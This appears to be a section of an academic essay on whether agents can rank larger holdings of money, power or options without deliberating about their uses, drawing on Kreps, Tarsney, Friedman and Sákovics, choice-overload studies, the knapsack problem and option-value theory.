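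Money lets a trader postpone choices by separating sale from purchase. Under barter, a hunter can't trade away a deer until he has decided what to take for it. If someone offers him money, he only has to judge whether the price is good enough, and a unit of account lets him compare two offers by comparing two numbers. Money also makes it easier to find goods and check their quality when he buys, whether that is today or next year. This doesn't give him a reason to wait, but it makes waiting safer, since he can expect to find what he wants once he has decided.

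Ostroy and Starr describe an extreme case in which traders have nothing to postpone. In economists Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu's model, people can sign contracts on a single day to buy or sell any good at any future date, under any circumstances that might arise. Markets never need to reopen, and money has no use. Real people don't trade like this, partly because such contracts are expensive to write and enforce, and many would never take effect. With ten goods, twelve months and two possible outcomes each month, a trader would have to provide for 8,190 possible situations and settle 81,900 quantities in advance. Someone who keeps money and shops every month meets only twelve of those situations and settles 120 quantities.

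In the comparison with the Arrow–Debreu model, though, money saves households the cost of contracts but not the work of planning. When Ostroy and Starr let markets reopen, their households still know all future prices and plan every purchase in advance. Money reduces the planning too only if a household can decide how much money to hold without first making the full plan. The hunter can sell a deer with no idea what he will buy. But to decide whether to spend another day hunting, he needs at least a rough idea of how much better off the extra money would make him.

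## Ranking larger holdings without listing their uses

The hunter can at least be sure that more coins are no worse than fewer, for the same reason that the agent in the shop could pick the larger account without considering any goods. One option *dominates* another if it is at least as good whatever the agent turns out to want, so the larger holding dominates the smaller one.

In the shop, let *A* be the bundles an agent can afford with 10 credits, *B* the bundles it can afford with 20, and *u* a measure of how much it likes each bundle. Then

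$$\max_{b\in B}u(b)\;\ge\;\max_{a\in A}u(a)\qquad\text{whenever }A\subseteq B$$

This holds for every *u*, so the agent can rely on it before it knows its own tastes.

The dominance argument requires that the agent can ignore the extra credits without being worse off for having them. It can't if the bank charges a fee on large balances, or if the shop raises its prices for rich customers. An agent that can't help thinking about everything it can afford has a similar problem, though it could ask a friend to hold ten of its credits. Even when the condition is met, dominance shows only that 20 credits are *at least* as good as 10, and they are no better for an agent that wants only one apple.

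### Dinner several months from now

Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied people who choose between sets of options now and pick one thing from the set later. His main condition is that a set is at least as good as any of its subsets:

$$x'\subseteq x\;\Rightarrow\;x\succeq x'$$

Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, illustrate this with a woman who must choose today the menu she will order from at a dinner several months away. If she knew exactly what she would want, a menu with fish and steak would be worth no more to her than a menu with only the better of the two. If she prefers the two-dish menu to either dish alone, she is acting as if she were unsure of her future tastes. Kreps proved that, under mild further assumptions, such a person ranks menus as if she gave each menu *x*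 the score

$$V(x)=\sum_{s\in S}\max_{b\in x}U(b,s)$$

Here each *s* is a taste she might have on the night, and *U(b,s)* is how much she would then like dish *b*. For each possible taste, she takes her rating of the best dish on the menu, and she adds up these ratings. Suppose she might rate fish 4 and steak 1, or fish 2 and steak 5. A menu with only fish or only steak scores 6, and a menu with both scores 9. Adding a pie that she would rate 1 either way leaves the score at 9.

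An extra dish cannot lower any term in the sum, so she can rank the longer menu at least as high as the shorter one without knowing any of the ratings. She needs the ratings to compare fish and steak with pie and salad, or to decide how much more to pay for a menu with a second dish.

A person can prefer larger menus without having a definite list of future tastes in mind. Dekel and colleagues describe someone who chooses among menus drawn from three dishes and always prefers a longer menu to a shorter one. Her choices fit a list of three possible tastes, each for only one dish. They fit equally well a list of three tastes that each rank all the dishes, with each dish coming first, second and third once. She might have neither list in mind and just be counting dishes.

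Kreps assumed as an axiom that a larger set of options is never worse. Dekel and colleagues dropped the axiom for most of their analysis, partly because an agent may find larger sets harder to analyse, a concern Gallow shares.

### Ranking power without knowing the goal

Tarsney asks what an observer who knows nothing about an agent's goals can predict about its choices. The agent moves through a decision tree until it reaches one of a finite number of outcomes. Some branches depend on its choices and others on chance, so each strategy gives it a *lottery*, meaning a probability for each outcome. 𝓛(*t*) is the set of lotteries it can get from a position *t*, such as having 10 credits or having 20.

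The agent maximises expected utility, and its utility function is drawn at random. Tarsney requires only that the draw favours no outcome in advance, rules out no range of utility functions, and has zero probability of producing an agent indifferent between all outcomes.

In the simplest of his definitions, *inclusion*, position *t* gives more power than *t′* if the agent can get every lottery from *t* that it can get from *t′*, and some others as well:

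$$\mathcal{L}(t')\subset\mathcal{L}(t)$$

His Proposition 1 is that a random agent is then more likely than not to choose *t*. The dominance argument shows that no agent does worse by choosing *t*, because the best lottery available from *t′* is also available from *t*. The rest of the proof shows that some agents do strictly better. If we plot each lottery as a point, the lotteries available from *t′* form a convex shape, because the agent can mix its strategies at random. A lottery available only from *t* lies outside this shape, so a flat surface can separate the two. That surface corresponds to a utility function that ranks the outside lottery above everything in the shape. Slightly different utility functions give the same ranking, so a random agent has some chance of having one of them. The remaining agents are indifferent and choose at random, so *t* is chosen more than half the time.

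*Interiority* is a stronger condition. It requires every lottery available from *t′* to lie strictly inside 𝓛(*t*), with room in every direction. By Proposition 2, a random agent will then choose *t* with probability 1. This is because the best lottery available from *t′* can be improved by moving a tiny amount of probability from an outcome the agent likes less to one it likes more. Since there is room in every direction, the improved lottery is available from *t*.

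The shop meets the condition for inclusion but not the one for interiority, which applies when the smaller holding never guarantees success. An agent with 10 credits can be sure of getting one apple, so if that is its only goal, 20 credits can't improve its chances. Interiority might apply to a research project if more money would always make a discovery a little more likely.

Tarsney suggests that more money, energy or compute might give an agent power in this stronger sense, though he calls the connection somewhat tenuous because it idealises these resources. He also thinks real options will rarely if ever satisfy either definition, since most choices close off something that another choice would leave open. He argues that the results are still informative, just as a theorem about free information is informative even though real information is almost never free.

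Tarsney's agents find their best strategy without effort, so his propositions don't answer Gallow's objection on their own. But they support part of the ranking premise, because neither proof depends on what the agent wants. If one holding includes another, an agent can know that the larger one is at least as good without considering any use for it.

### Holdings that differ in kind

In many pairs of holdings, neither includes the other, so inclusion can't rank them. Tarsney's Proposition 5 shows that no definition of power can fully solve this, because no complete ranking of positions guarantees that an agent with randomly drawn goals is at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked of two positions, whatever distribution the goals come from.

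His proof compares two kinds of influence. Suppose a diplomat will be sent to one of ten cities at random. One friend offers to remove one city of her choice from the list, leaving each of the others with a 1/9 chance. Another offers to make one city three times as likely as any other, giving it a 1/4 chance and each of the rest 1/12. She can accept only one offer. The table shows her chance of a posting she likes.

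| The diplomat's tastes | Strike out one city | Favour one city |
|---|---|---|
| Happy anywhere except one city | 100% | 92% |
| Happy in only one city | 11% | 25% |

Most diplomats will want to strike out a city if most are easy to please, and to favour one if most are hard to please. An observer who doesn't know which type is more common can't say which offer gives a diplomat more power, in the sense of power that predicts her choice. Only near-absolute power avoids this problem, because it outranks almost any other position.

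Tarsney also considered measuring power by how wide a range of outcomes an agent can bring about, regardless of which outcomes they are. If a bookshop and a grocer each sell ten goods at one credit each, a 20-credit voucher for the grocer gives more power by this standard than a 10-credit voucher for the bookshop. He proved that a random agent is at least as likely to choose the larger voucher. This may help an observer, but the agent might only want books, so it has to think about what it would buy before choosing between vouchers for different shops.

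Markets can make some unlike holdings comparable. Suppose an agent is choosing between 20 credits and a month of computing time. If it can sell the computing time for 25 credits, the computing time dominates, because the agent could sell it, buy anything that 20 credits would buy and have 5 left over. If it can rent the same computing time for 18 credits, the money dominates. But if the computing time sells for 15 credits and costs 25 to rent, neither dominates, because the agent can't trade either one for the other. The gap between buying and selling prices tends to be wide for illiquid resources, so the agent is most likely to have to compare particular uses when it holds something other than money.

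### How much more is worth

Even when one holding dominates another, the agent doesn't know how much to give up for the better one. If it has to work an afternoon for the extra ten credits, the larger account no longer dominates the smaller one, because the agent loses the afternoon.

The same problem arises with risk. Suppose an agent can keep a smaller holding or try for a larger one, with a probability *p* of ending up with some bad outcome instead. Tarsney shows that if the larger holding is better in the sense of interiority, the agent will accept the gamble as long as *p* is small enough. How small depends on the utilities:

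$$p<\frac{u_{\text{large}}-u_{\text{small}}}{u_{\text{large}}-u_{\text{bad}}}$$

If the larger holding is worth 0.80, the smaller 0.79 and the bad outcome 0, the agent should accept a risk of up to 1.25%. If the smaller holding is worth only 0.40, it should accept a risk of up to 50%. The larger holding dominates in both cases, so the agent can't use dominance to determine which case it is in.

The ranking premise therefore needs a way to estimate the value of a larger holding without going through its uses. Friedman and Sákovics (2015), in *Tractable consumer choice*, propose one for everyday shopping. In their example, John wants champagne for his wedding anniversary, and the only bottle in town costs $100. In standard general equilibrium theory, he would have to consider how buying it affects every other purchase for the rest of his life. Textbooks offer a simpler method: he checks whether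 the bottle fits his budget for presents. But they don't explain where the budget comes from, and a fixed budget prevents him from making up for an expensive bottle by spending a little less next month.

Instead, Friedman and Sákovics have John use his marginal value of money, λ, which is how much better off he would be with one more dollar for the rest of his life. He should buy the bottle if it is worth more to him than 100λ. More formally, if he has *L* to spend over his lifetime, he chooses an amount *x* of a good with price *p* to maximise

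$$u(x)+V(L-px)$$

where *u* is the benefit of the good and *V* is the most benefit he can get from the rest of his money. At the best amount,

$$u'(x)=\lambda p,\qquad \lambda=V'(L-px)$$

All his other possible purchases affect this choice only through the single number λ. This holds only if the purchase is *separable*, meaning that its benefit doesn't depend on what else he buys. He might need to choose wine and cheese together, but he could choose them separately from cereal and milk.

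To calculate *V* exactly, John would have to solve the whole problem, since *V* depends on his best plan for the rest of his life. He saves effort by estimating λ from experience. If the least worthwhile things he regularly buys give him about one unit of benefit per dollar, he would lose roughly one unit by having a dollar less. He can use the same estimate for each small purchase and revise it when he gets news about his income or sees new prices.

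The hunter can use the same method to decide whether to work another day. If a day's hunting brings in ten coins, it is worth about 10λ to him, which he can compare with the value of a day's rest. He doesn't need to know what the coins will buy, but he does need some experience of what coins have bought him. λ summarises his earlier thinking about uses, and much of the effort he saves comes from reusing it.

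Firms use similar numbers. *An Analysis of Bid-Price Controls for Network Revenue Management* (Talluri and van Ryzin, 1998) describes how an airline can set a threshold price for a seat on each flight. It sells a journey only if the fare is higher than the sum of the thresholds for its flights. If the thresholds are $150 and $220, the airline accepts $400 for a journey on both flights and refuses $350. It doesn't have to work out which later passengers might want the seats.

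### When the estimate misleads

Talluri and van Ryzin proved that threshold prices are not optimal in general. For example, suppose an airline has one seat left on each of two flights and knows that a passenger will pay $300 for both tomorrow. Today it should refuse $200 for either seat alone, so each threshold must be at least $200. But it should accept $350 for the pair, and thresholds that add up to $400 or more would make it refuse. No pair of thresholds leads to the right decision on all three offers, because the seats are worth more together than apart. A company that needs a thousand linked chips to train a model has the same problem if it values them one at a time.

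The marginal value of money, λ, is also less reliable for large sums. Friedman and Sákovics give an example in which John has $1 million to spend over his lifetime, and its value to him rises with the logarithm of the amount. Spending $100 on champagne raises λ by only about a hundredth of one percent, but spending $500,000 on a house would double it. A large gain lowers λ, so a second million dollars would be worth only 69% of what he would expect from multiplying a million by his present λ. An agent can safely treat λ as fixed only if the gain in resources it is considering is too small to transform its position.

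As long as each extra dollar is worth less than the one before, the present λ sets an upper limit on the value of a gain. Lumpy purchases can remove that limit. If someone needs a $20,000 operation, has $19,000 and can't borrow, the next thousand dollars may be worth more to her than the previous ten thousand. She can't learn this from her past spending on groceries. She has to consider a particular use for the money, the operation. Friedman and Sákovics extend their model to indivisible goods and to limits on ready cash, but λ is then no longer a single number, because it jumps as available cash changes.

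An agent in new circumstances may also lack relevant past spending to learn from. A hunter who moves to a city may find that coins buy things he has never considered, and an agent with its first budget has no past spending at all. Market prices only partly make up for this, because they show how much money the agent would have to give up for something, but not how much good that money would otherwise do it.

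### What shoppers leave out

An agent with a good estimate of λ would already account for the other uses of its money when it considered a price. Frederick, Novemsky and colleagues (2009), in *Opportunity Cost Neglect*, tested whether people do this. An *opportunity cost* is what someone gives up by making a choice, such as the other things the same money could buy. One of the researchers had spent nearly an hour in a shop trying to choose between a $1,000 stereo and a $700 one. The salesman asked whether he would rather have the $1,000 stereo, or the $700 one and $300 worth of CDs. The researcher immediately bought the cheaper stereo.

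In the experiments, some participants saw an ordinary choice and others got a reminder that money has other uses. In the first, 150 students imagined finding a DVD they wanted for $14.99. Half chose between buying it and "Not buy", and the other half chose between buying it and keeping the $14.99 for other purchases. The table shows the share who turned down the DVD or, in the later experiments, chose the cheaper product.

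| Choice | Reminder | Without reminder | With reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| DVD for $14.99, or nothing | Keep the money for other purchases | 25% | 45% |
| iPod for $399 or $299 (buyers only) | The cheaper one leaves $100 in cash | 37% | 73% |
| Mug for $10 or $3.99, with real money | The cheaper one leaves $6.01 to spend on something else | 40% | 60% |
| Stereo for $1,000 or $700 | The cheaper one leaves $300 | 59% | 82% |
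| Two phones, $20 apart | Participants first listed things they would like for about $20 | 30% | 47% |

The reminders did more than draw attention to the difference in price. When the researchers described the more expensive stereo as costing $300 more, 51% chose the cheaper one, which was not significantly different from the 59% who did so without any prompt. Thinking more carefully also did little to replace the reminder. In another stereo experiment, with 235 students, some listed the advantages and disadvantages of each option before choosing, and the reminder still raised the cheaper stereo's share from 70% to 86%. Only 13% of those who made lists without a reminder mentioned anything else they could buy with the money, compared with 30% of those who had one.

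Most people seem to handle money without listing its other uses, as the ranking premise requires. They still respond to prices, but Frederick and colleagues point out that they may be comparing a price with what they usually pay, or may simply dislike paying. If they had a reliable λ, reminding them that they would still have any money they didn't spend should have made no difference, since they already knew that. The DVD results suggest that about one student in five would have bought the DVD with one wording and not with the other. Unless those students hardly cared either way, one of the two choices was a mistake.

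Frederick and colleagues note that people rarely regret buying the better and more expensive product. They don't take this as proof that such purchases are wise, because people also lose track of what else they could have bought with the money.

Later experiments found a smaller effect. Maguire, Persson and Tinghög (2023), in *Opportunity cost neglect*, combined 39 experiments with 12,093 participants and found an average effect of 0.22 standard deviations. It fell to 0.16 when they left out the original 2009 experiments, which had unusually large effects. With an effect of 0.16, a reminder would raise the share of shoppers who turn down a product from, say, 50% to about 57%. All the choices were hypothetical except those involving the mugs. The evidence is strongest for consumer purchases, which were the subject of 21 of the 39 experiments.

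Frederick and colleagues had expected very poor people to be an exception, because a tight budget often forces them to compare one purchase with another. But in *Evidence for Opportunity Cost Neglect in the Poor* (2018), Plantinga and colleagues found that reminders reduced willingness to buy just as much among people with low incomes as among those with higher incomes. Frequently comparing purchases doesn't seem to be enough to give people a reliable λ.

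Still, nobody could list every possible use of their money. When a friend asked the stereo buyer whether a $3 truffle had been worth it, he thought of six Snickers bars, a better glass of wine and a slightly larger apartment next year. He then thought of cancelling his satellite TV to buy more truffles, and admitted he didn't know.

These experiments are mostly about spending, but Frederick and colleagues also found an effect on how people feel about gaining money. After listing a few things they could buy with a particular sum, people expected to react more strongly to finding or losing $20 and were less willing to take a pay cut for a more satisfying job. People who don't think about the uses of money may therefore undervalue getting more of it. But making the list could also have led people to overvalue money, since they tend to list things they want.

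## Whether a larger menu costs more thought

Nobody can list every use of their money, but an agent that is free to ignore most of the uses may not need to. Gallow's objection assumes that a larger menu requires more deliberation. In the earlier example with 99 options, the agent had to look at all of them, and each look reduced its reward by 0.01, which used up its whole expected reward. Now suppose it can stop whenever it likes. Its best policy is to take the first option worth at least 0.86, because looking at another would then improve on that option by less than 0.01 on average. It will look at about seven of the 99 options and can expect a net reward of 0.86. With nine options, the same policy yields 0.84, because the agent more often reaches the end of the menu without finding a good one.

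The longer menu is therefore slightly better for an agent that can stop searching early, but far worse for one that must examine every option. Economists have built formal models of both kinds of agent.

### Two models of costly thinking

Ergin and Sarver (2010), in *A Unique Costly Contemplation Representation*, describe an agent who is unsure of her own tastes and can think about them, at a cost, before she chooses. Like Kreps, they study how she ranks menus before choosing anything from them. She gives a menu *A* the value

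$$V(A)=\max_{G\in\mathcal{G}}\left(\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{p\in A}\mathbb{E}[U\mid G]\cdot p\right]-c(G)\right)$$

Here *G* is a way of thinking available to her, *c(G)* is the effort it takes, and *U* stands for her tastes. After thinking, she picks the option *p* she expects to like best. The outer maximum means she also chooses how much to think.

Suppose the woman who must choose a menu for a dinner several months away is equally likely to rate fish 4 and steak 1, or fish 2 and steak 5. Working out which ratings are hers takes effort equivalent to losing 2 points. If she does the thinking, she can expect 4.5 − 2 = 2.5. If she orders the fish without thinking, she can expect 3. So she orders the fish, and the two-dish menu is worth as much to her as a menu with only fish. If the effort were equivalent to losing only 1 point, she would do the thinking, and the longer menu would be worth 3.5.

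In this model an extra dish can never make her worse off, because any way of thinking she would use with the short menu is also open to her with the long one, for the same effort. Ergin and Sarver argue that the effort of thinking is no reason to want a smaller menu, since an agent who chooses how much to think can avoid overanalysing by ignoring options. They allow that regret or temptation could make her prefer a smaller menu, but leave both out of the model.

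They also describe a result from Ergin's earlier model (2003), that an agent's ranking of menus fits a formula of this kind if and only if the agent never prefers a menu to a larger one that contains it. A consistent preference for larger menus is therefore no evidence that an agent finds thinking easy.

Ortoleva (2008), in *The Price of Flexibility*, wanted to model the opposite behaviour. In his example, a woman is choosing between three telephone companies that differ only in their calling plans. Company A offers three plans. Company B offers those three and three more, and company C offers all six of B's plans among a total of 40. She prefers B to A because she is more likely to find a plan that suits her. But she may also prefer B to C, because she dreads having to choose from 40 plans. In Ortoleva's model, the value of a menu is

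$$W(A)=\sum_{s\in S}\mu(s)\max_{y\in A}u(y;s)-C(A)$$

The first part is Kreps's score for a menu, with each possible taste *s* weighted by its probability *μ(s)*. It is the menu's value if thinking had no cost. (Ortoleva's more general version allows some negative weights to account for temptation.) The second part, *C(A)*, is the cost of thinking she expects when choosing from the menu. It is zero for a menu with one option and never negative.

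If *C* is 2 for the menu with fish and steak, that menu is worth 4.5 − 2 = 2.5, so the diner would rather go to a restaurant that serves only fish, which is worth 3. The ratings and the cost of thinking are the same as before, and the only difference is that in Ortoleva's model she can't order the fish without thinking first. Ortoleva describes his agent as someone who expects to think too hard when the time comes, as if thinking were a temptation, and who picks a short menu to avoid this.

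### What it takes to ignore an option

The models disagree largely because they differ on whether the agent is free to ignore options. But ignoring options can take effort too. Ergin and Sarver assume in a footnote that reading the menu takes no effort, and that only working out one's tastes does. A customer of company C who wants to consider just six plans has to decide which six. If she has company B's leaflet, she can ask C for the plans listed in it, and the other 34 do her no harm. Without the leaflet, she can still look at six of the 40 and stop, but those six may suit her less well than B's. Gallow's curated list is valuable for the same reason, since whoever made it has already done part of the work.

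People may want a smaller menu because it contains information about what is good or because choosing from it takes less thought. Salgado (2006), in *Choosing to Have Less Choice*, separated these two reasons. In the part of her experiment that Ortoleva describes, participants had to choose one of 50 lotteries. Before choosing, they could ask a computer to replace the 50 with five drawn at random, which they would not see until they had accepted. The random draw gave no information about which lotteries were good, but 48% of participants took it. When the original menu had 25 lotteries, 32% did.

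They gave up a good deal. If the lotteries' values were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best of 50 would be worth about 0.98 on average, the best of 25 about 0.96, and the best of five about 0.83. Picking any five lotteries themselves and ignoring the rest would have been just as good as taking the computer's draw. Many participants behaved more like Ortoleva's agent than like Ergin and Sarver's. Regret doesn't seem to explain this, because they behaved much the same whether or not they expected to learn afterwards which lottery had been best. The effects also didn't disappear as participants gained experience with the task. Still, about half of those with 50 lotteries, and two thirds of those with 25, kept the whole menu.

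### Choice overload

Psychologists call it *choice overload* when a larger menu leaves people worse off. The best-known example is a 2000 study by Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper, who set up a tasting table in a supermarket. Of the customers who stopped at the table, 30% bought a jam when it displayed six kinds and 3% when it displayed 24. Later results were mixed. Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd (2010), in *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?*, report that an attempt to repeat the jam study in a German supermarket found no such effect. They combined 50 experiments with 5,036 participants and found an average effect near zero (0.02 standard deviations, 95% confidence interval −0.09 to 0.12). People with expertise or clear preferences tended to benefit from more options. Chernev, Bockenholt and Goodman (2015), in *When Product Assortment Leads to Choice Overload*, analysed 99 results from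 7,202 participants and found an overall effect once they allowed for differences between the studies. Overload was more likely when the options were complex, the task was difficult, or people were unsure what they wanted or were trying to save effort. Zhang and Xu (2021), in *Reconciling the Paradoxical Findings of Choice Overload Through an Analytical Lens*, argue that the conflicting results are consistent if satisfaction rises and then falls as options are added, peaking earlier in some situations than in others.

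The usual test may also miss some overload. Dean, Ravindran and Stoye (2022), in *A Better Test of Choice Overload*, point out that a larger menu should make people more likely to buy, since it is more likely to contain something they like. When there were six kinds of jam, 12% of all shoppers who passed the table bought one. If each kind had the same independent chance of appealing to a shopper, 24 kinds should have sold to about 38%. If 15% had bought one, the usual test would have found no overload, even though this was less than half the expected number of buyers.

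In their own experiment, 1,832 people could keep $3.50 or exchange it for a payment written out in words as a sum of several numbers. People kept the $3.50 more often with a menu of 12 sums than with the most attractive of the one- and two-sum menus, but less often than with those small menus on average. This is roughly what one would expect if people looked at a few of the 12 sums and ignored the rest. They would miss some good options, but their deliberation set would hardly grow with the menu.

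Language models make more mistakes when the menu grows. In *Overwhelmed by Choice*, Lin, Seth and colleagues (2026) gave models between 5 and 160 candidate answers, one of them right, and accuracy fell on every task as the number of candidates rose. Prompt length didn't fully explain the drop, since adding thousands of words of irrelevant text without adding candidates did not reproduce it. The models were also less likely to find the right answer when it came late in the list. Most of the models were small and open-weight, but a strong closed model also became less accurate.

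Lin and colleagues then had one small model, Llama-3.1-8B, choose in stages, first within small groups of candidates and then among the winners. With 160 candidates, this raised its accuracy by roughly 20 percentage points on two of the tasks, answering questions and diagnosing patients. The menu was as long as before, but the model compared fewer candidates at a time.

### Credit by credit

Making a menu longer can even make the choice easier. Ortoleva imagines someone adding "get ten million dollars" to a wine list, after which nobody needs to think about the wine. He separates two parts of the thinking cost, and shows that under certain conditions they simply add up:

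$$C(A)=c_s(|A|)+c_I(P(A))$$

The first part, *c_s*, is the cost of searching the menu, which rises with the number of options |*A*|. The second, *c_I*, is the cost of working out what one wants. It depends on *P(A)*, the least an agent has to know about her own tastes to be sure of picking the best option. The diner choosing between fish and steak has to find out which of her two possible tastes she has. If the restaurant adds a pie that she would rate 1 either way, she has to read one more line but doesn't need to learn anything more about her tastes.

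The shop with ten goods shows that the length of a menu may matter little. Suppose that the benefit of each good doesn't depend on what else the agent buys, and that each further unit of a good adds less than the one before. The agent can then spend its credits one at a time. For each credit, it works out how much one more unit of each good would add, and buys the good that adds most. At ten evaluations per credit, this takes 100 evaluations for 10 credits and 200 for 20.

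| | 10 credits | 20 credits | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bundles the agent can afford | 184,756 | 30,045,015 | 163-fold |
| Evaluations when spending credit by credit | 100 | 200 | 2-fold |

If each evaluation takes one second, the agent needs less than two minutes with 10 credits and a little over three with 20. Going through every bundle would take it days or months.

The quick method finds the best bundle. Suppose the first three apples are worth 8, 5 and 2, the first three loaves are worth 7, 6 and 1, and the agent has three credits. It buys an apple, then a loaf, then another loaf, which are the three most valuable units in the shop and total 21. Because benefits diminish, the agent never has to buy a poor first unit to reach a better second one, so it can always buy the best remaining unit next.

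An agent that remembers its evaluations needs even fewer of them. Each purchase changes the value of the next unit only for the good just bought, so the agent can reuse the other nine values. It needs 19 evaluations to spend 10 credits and 29 to spend 20. An agent with 20 credits also buys the same first ten units as an agent with 10, so the extra credits don't change its earlier decisions.

This is a favourable case, and both assumptions matter. Suppose the shop also sells lamps and oil at one credit each. Each is useless without the other, but together they are worth 12, and no unit of anything else is worth more than 5. An agent with two credits that spends them one at a time will never buy either, and ends up with at most 10. To find the lamp and oil, it has to consider goods in pairs. Ten goods make 45 pairs, plus 120 groups of three if the agent has to check those too. If any combination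 might be especially valuable, the agent can't rule out a bundle without considering it, so the work grows as fast as the menu.

Agents often know which goods go together, so they can treat a lamp and its oil as one purchase. But someone spending money on a research programme or a new company may not know in advance which purchases go together, and much of the thinking goes into finding out.

### When purchases are indivisible

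Large purchases cause a different difficulty, because an agent can't buy half a bicycle. Computer scientists call the resulting choice the *knapsack problem*. Each item *i* has a cost *w* and a value *v*, and the agent wants the most valuable set of items that fits its budget *W*:

$$\max\sum_i v_i x_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_i w_i x_i\le W,\qquad x_i\in\{0,1\}$$

Here *x* is 1 for an item the agent buys and 0 for one it leaves.

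Suppose a stove costs 6 credits and is worth 13, while a bicycle and a radio cost 5 credits each and are worth 10 each. The stove gives the most value per credit, but an agent with 10 credits that buys it can't use the other 4. It would do better to buy the bicycle and the radio, which are worth 20 together. With 11 credits, it should buy the stove and one of the other two, for a total value of 23. One extra credit changes the plan, which never happened when the agent bought small units with diminishing benefits.

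With 30 items there are more than a billion possible sets. Computer scientists know of no method that solves every knapsack problem quickly, and most doubt that one exists. But many cases are manageable. If prices are whole numbers of credits, the agent can go through the items one at a time and record the best it could do with each possible budget. For 30 items and a budget of 100 credits, that takes about 3,000 steps. Fast methods also exist for an agent that will accept a result within, say, 1% of the best. The problem is hard only when there are many items, the prices are large and finely graded numbers, and the agent needs the best possible set.

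The choice becomes trivial once the agent can afford everything it wants. With 16 credits, it can buy the stove, the bicycle and the radio, and it has nothing to compare. If it wants 30 items that cost 500 credits in total and it has 500 credits, it can afford every one of the billion or so possible sets of those items. Its menu is as long as it can get, but it only has to add up the prices. An agent with almost no money also has an easy problem, since it can afford hardly anything. The hard cases are in between, so an agent that becomes richer may have more to think about for a while and then less.

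This is true only if the list of wanted items stays the same. Someone who can afford all 30 things may start thinking about buying a house, and then about which house to buy.

### Scarcity and slack

The economist Sendhil Mullainathan and the psychologist Eldar Shafir described something like the knapsack problem in their book *Scarcity* (2013). A traveller with a small suitcase has to decide what to take out to fit an umbrella, while one with a large suitcase just puts it in. They call the spare room *slack*, and argue that people with plenty of money also have slack and so think less about trade-offs.

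With the psychologist Anuj Shah, they looked for evidence in *Scarcity Frames Value* (2015). Many people will cross town to save a fixed sum on a cheap item but not to save the same sum on an expensive one, although the money would buy the same things either way. Shah, Shafir and Mullainathan found that irrelevant details of this kind had less influence on people with less money. They suggest that poorer people judge a saving by what else they need to buy with it. If so, having more can reduce deliberation about trade-offs, which is the opposite of what we would expect from Gallow's objection.

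Attempts to repeat research on scarcity have had mixed results. In an earlier paper from 2012, the same three researchers reported that players given fewer guesses or shots in laboratory games concentrated harder, borrowed too much from later rounds and did worse on a later test of attention. In 2018, a team led by Colin Camerer repeated 21 social science experiments from *Nature* and *Science*, and the result on attention was among the eight that failed. When the original researchers then repeated their own studies, the result on attention failed again, but the results on borrowing held up better. In 2021, a group led by Michael O'Donnell repeated 20 studies on the psychology of scarcity, with some clear successes and some clear failures. Plantinga and colleagues found that people with low incomes neglect opportunity costs as much as others do, which also counts against a simple version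 of the theory.

If richer people do think less about trade-offs, it may be because they have less to lose by choosing badly, not because they have fewer trade-offs to consider. The traveller with the large suitcase can pack an umbrella she never opens and hardly notice the mistake unless she later needs the space.

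## The value of waiting for information

The traveller with the small suitcase could also wait for tomorrow's weather forecast before deciding about the umbrella, since thinking harder tonight won't tell her whether it will rain. *Option value* is economists' term for the gain from being able to decide after learning more instead of committing now. It gives an agent a reason to hold money and postpone choices even if choosing takes no effort.

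### Forests and farmland

The idea comes largely from two papers on the environment. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that uncertainty about an activity's environmental costs can lower its net benefits, and that an efficient policy will then generally restrict the activity. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. He proved that planners who replace uncertain values with averages make irreversible choices too often, even if they don't mind risk.

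Suppose a planner can clear a forest for farmland worth 100. The forest itself is worth either 160 or 20, with equal chance, depending on which plants grow in it. It is worth 90 on average, so a planner who compares averages will clear it. But if a survey will show next year what the forest is worth, she can wait for the result, keep the forest if it is worth 160 and clear it if it is worth 20. This plan is worth 130 on average, 30 more than clearing now, so she should be willing to give up as much as 30 in lost harvests to wait.

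Comparing averages leads to too much clearing because a planner who leaves the forest alone this year can still clear it next year, but can't put it back once it is cleared. In practice, irreversibility is a matter of degree. A new forest may grow that looks much like the old one but works differently as an ecosystem, according to *Quasi-option value*, an OECD chapter on environmental cost-benefit analysis.

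### The factory

Dixit and Pindyck, in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), applied similar reasoning to firms. In one of their examples, a firm can spend 1,600 on a factory that will make one widget a year forever, with no running costs. A widget sells for 200 this year. Next year the price will change permanently to either 300 or 100, with equal probability. The interest rate is 10%.

The average price from next year is 200, and 200 a year for ever is worth 2,000 today at 10% interest. Building the factory now is therefore worth

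$$-1600+200+2000=600$$

The firm could instead wait a year and build only if the price rises. It would then pay 1,600 for a factory worth 3,300, which is 300 in the first year and 3,000 for all the years after that. The chance of this is one half, and the gain is a year away, so waiting is worth

$$\frac{1}{2}\times\frac{3300-1600}{1.1}\approx 773$$

Waiting therefore adds about 173, although building now would also have been profitable.

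*Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* (2015) adds the case of a firm that waits a year but learns nothing. Its project is worth 545, which is 55 less than if it had built the factory at once, because it loses 200 in revenue and saves only 145 by paying the 1,600 a year later. Information is worth 227 to a firm that waits, because it keeps the firm from spending 1,600 on a factory worth 1,100. The 227 is the present value of a one-half chance of losing 500 a year from now.

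Waiting can also be the worse choice. If the factory costs 1,200 and nothing else changes, a price fall would cost the firm only 100, so learning of it in advance is worth much less.

| | Factory costs 1,600 | Factory costs 1,200 |
|---|---|---|
| Build now | 600 | 1,000 |
| Build next year, having learned nothing | 545 | 909 |
| Build next year only if the price rises | 773 | 955 |
| Gain from waiting for the news | 173 | −45 |

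The firm should wait if the factory costs more than about 1,283 and build now if it costs less. Even at a cost of 1,600, it should build now if the chance of a price rise is above 88%. Pindyck (1990) works out both thresholds for a factory half the size in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*.

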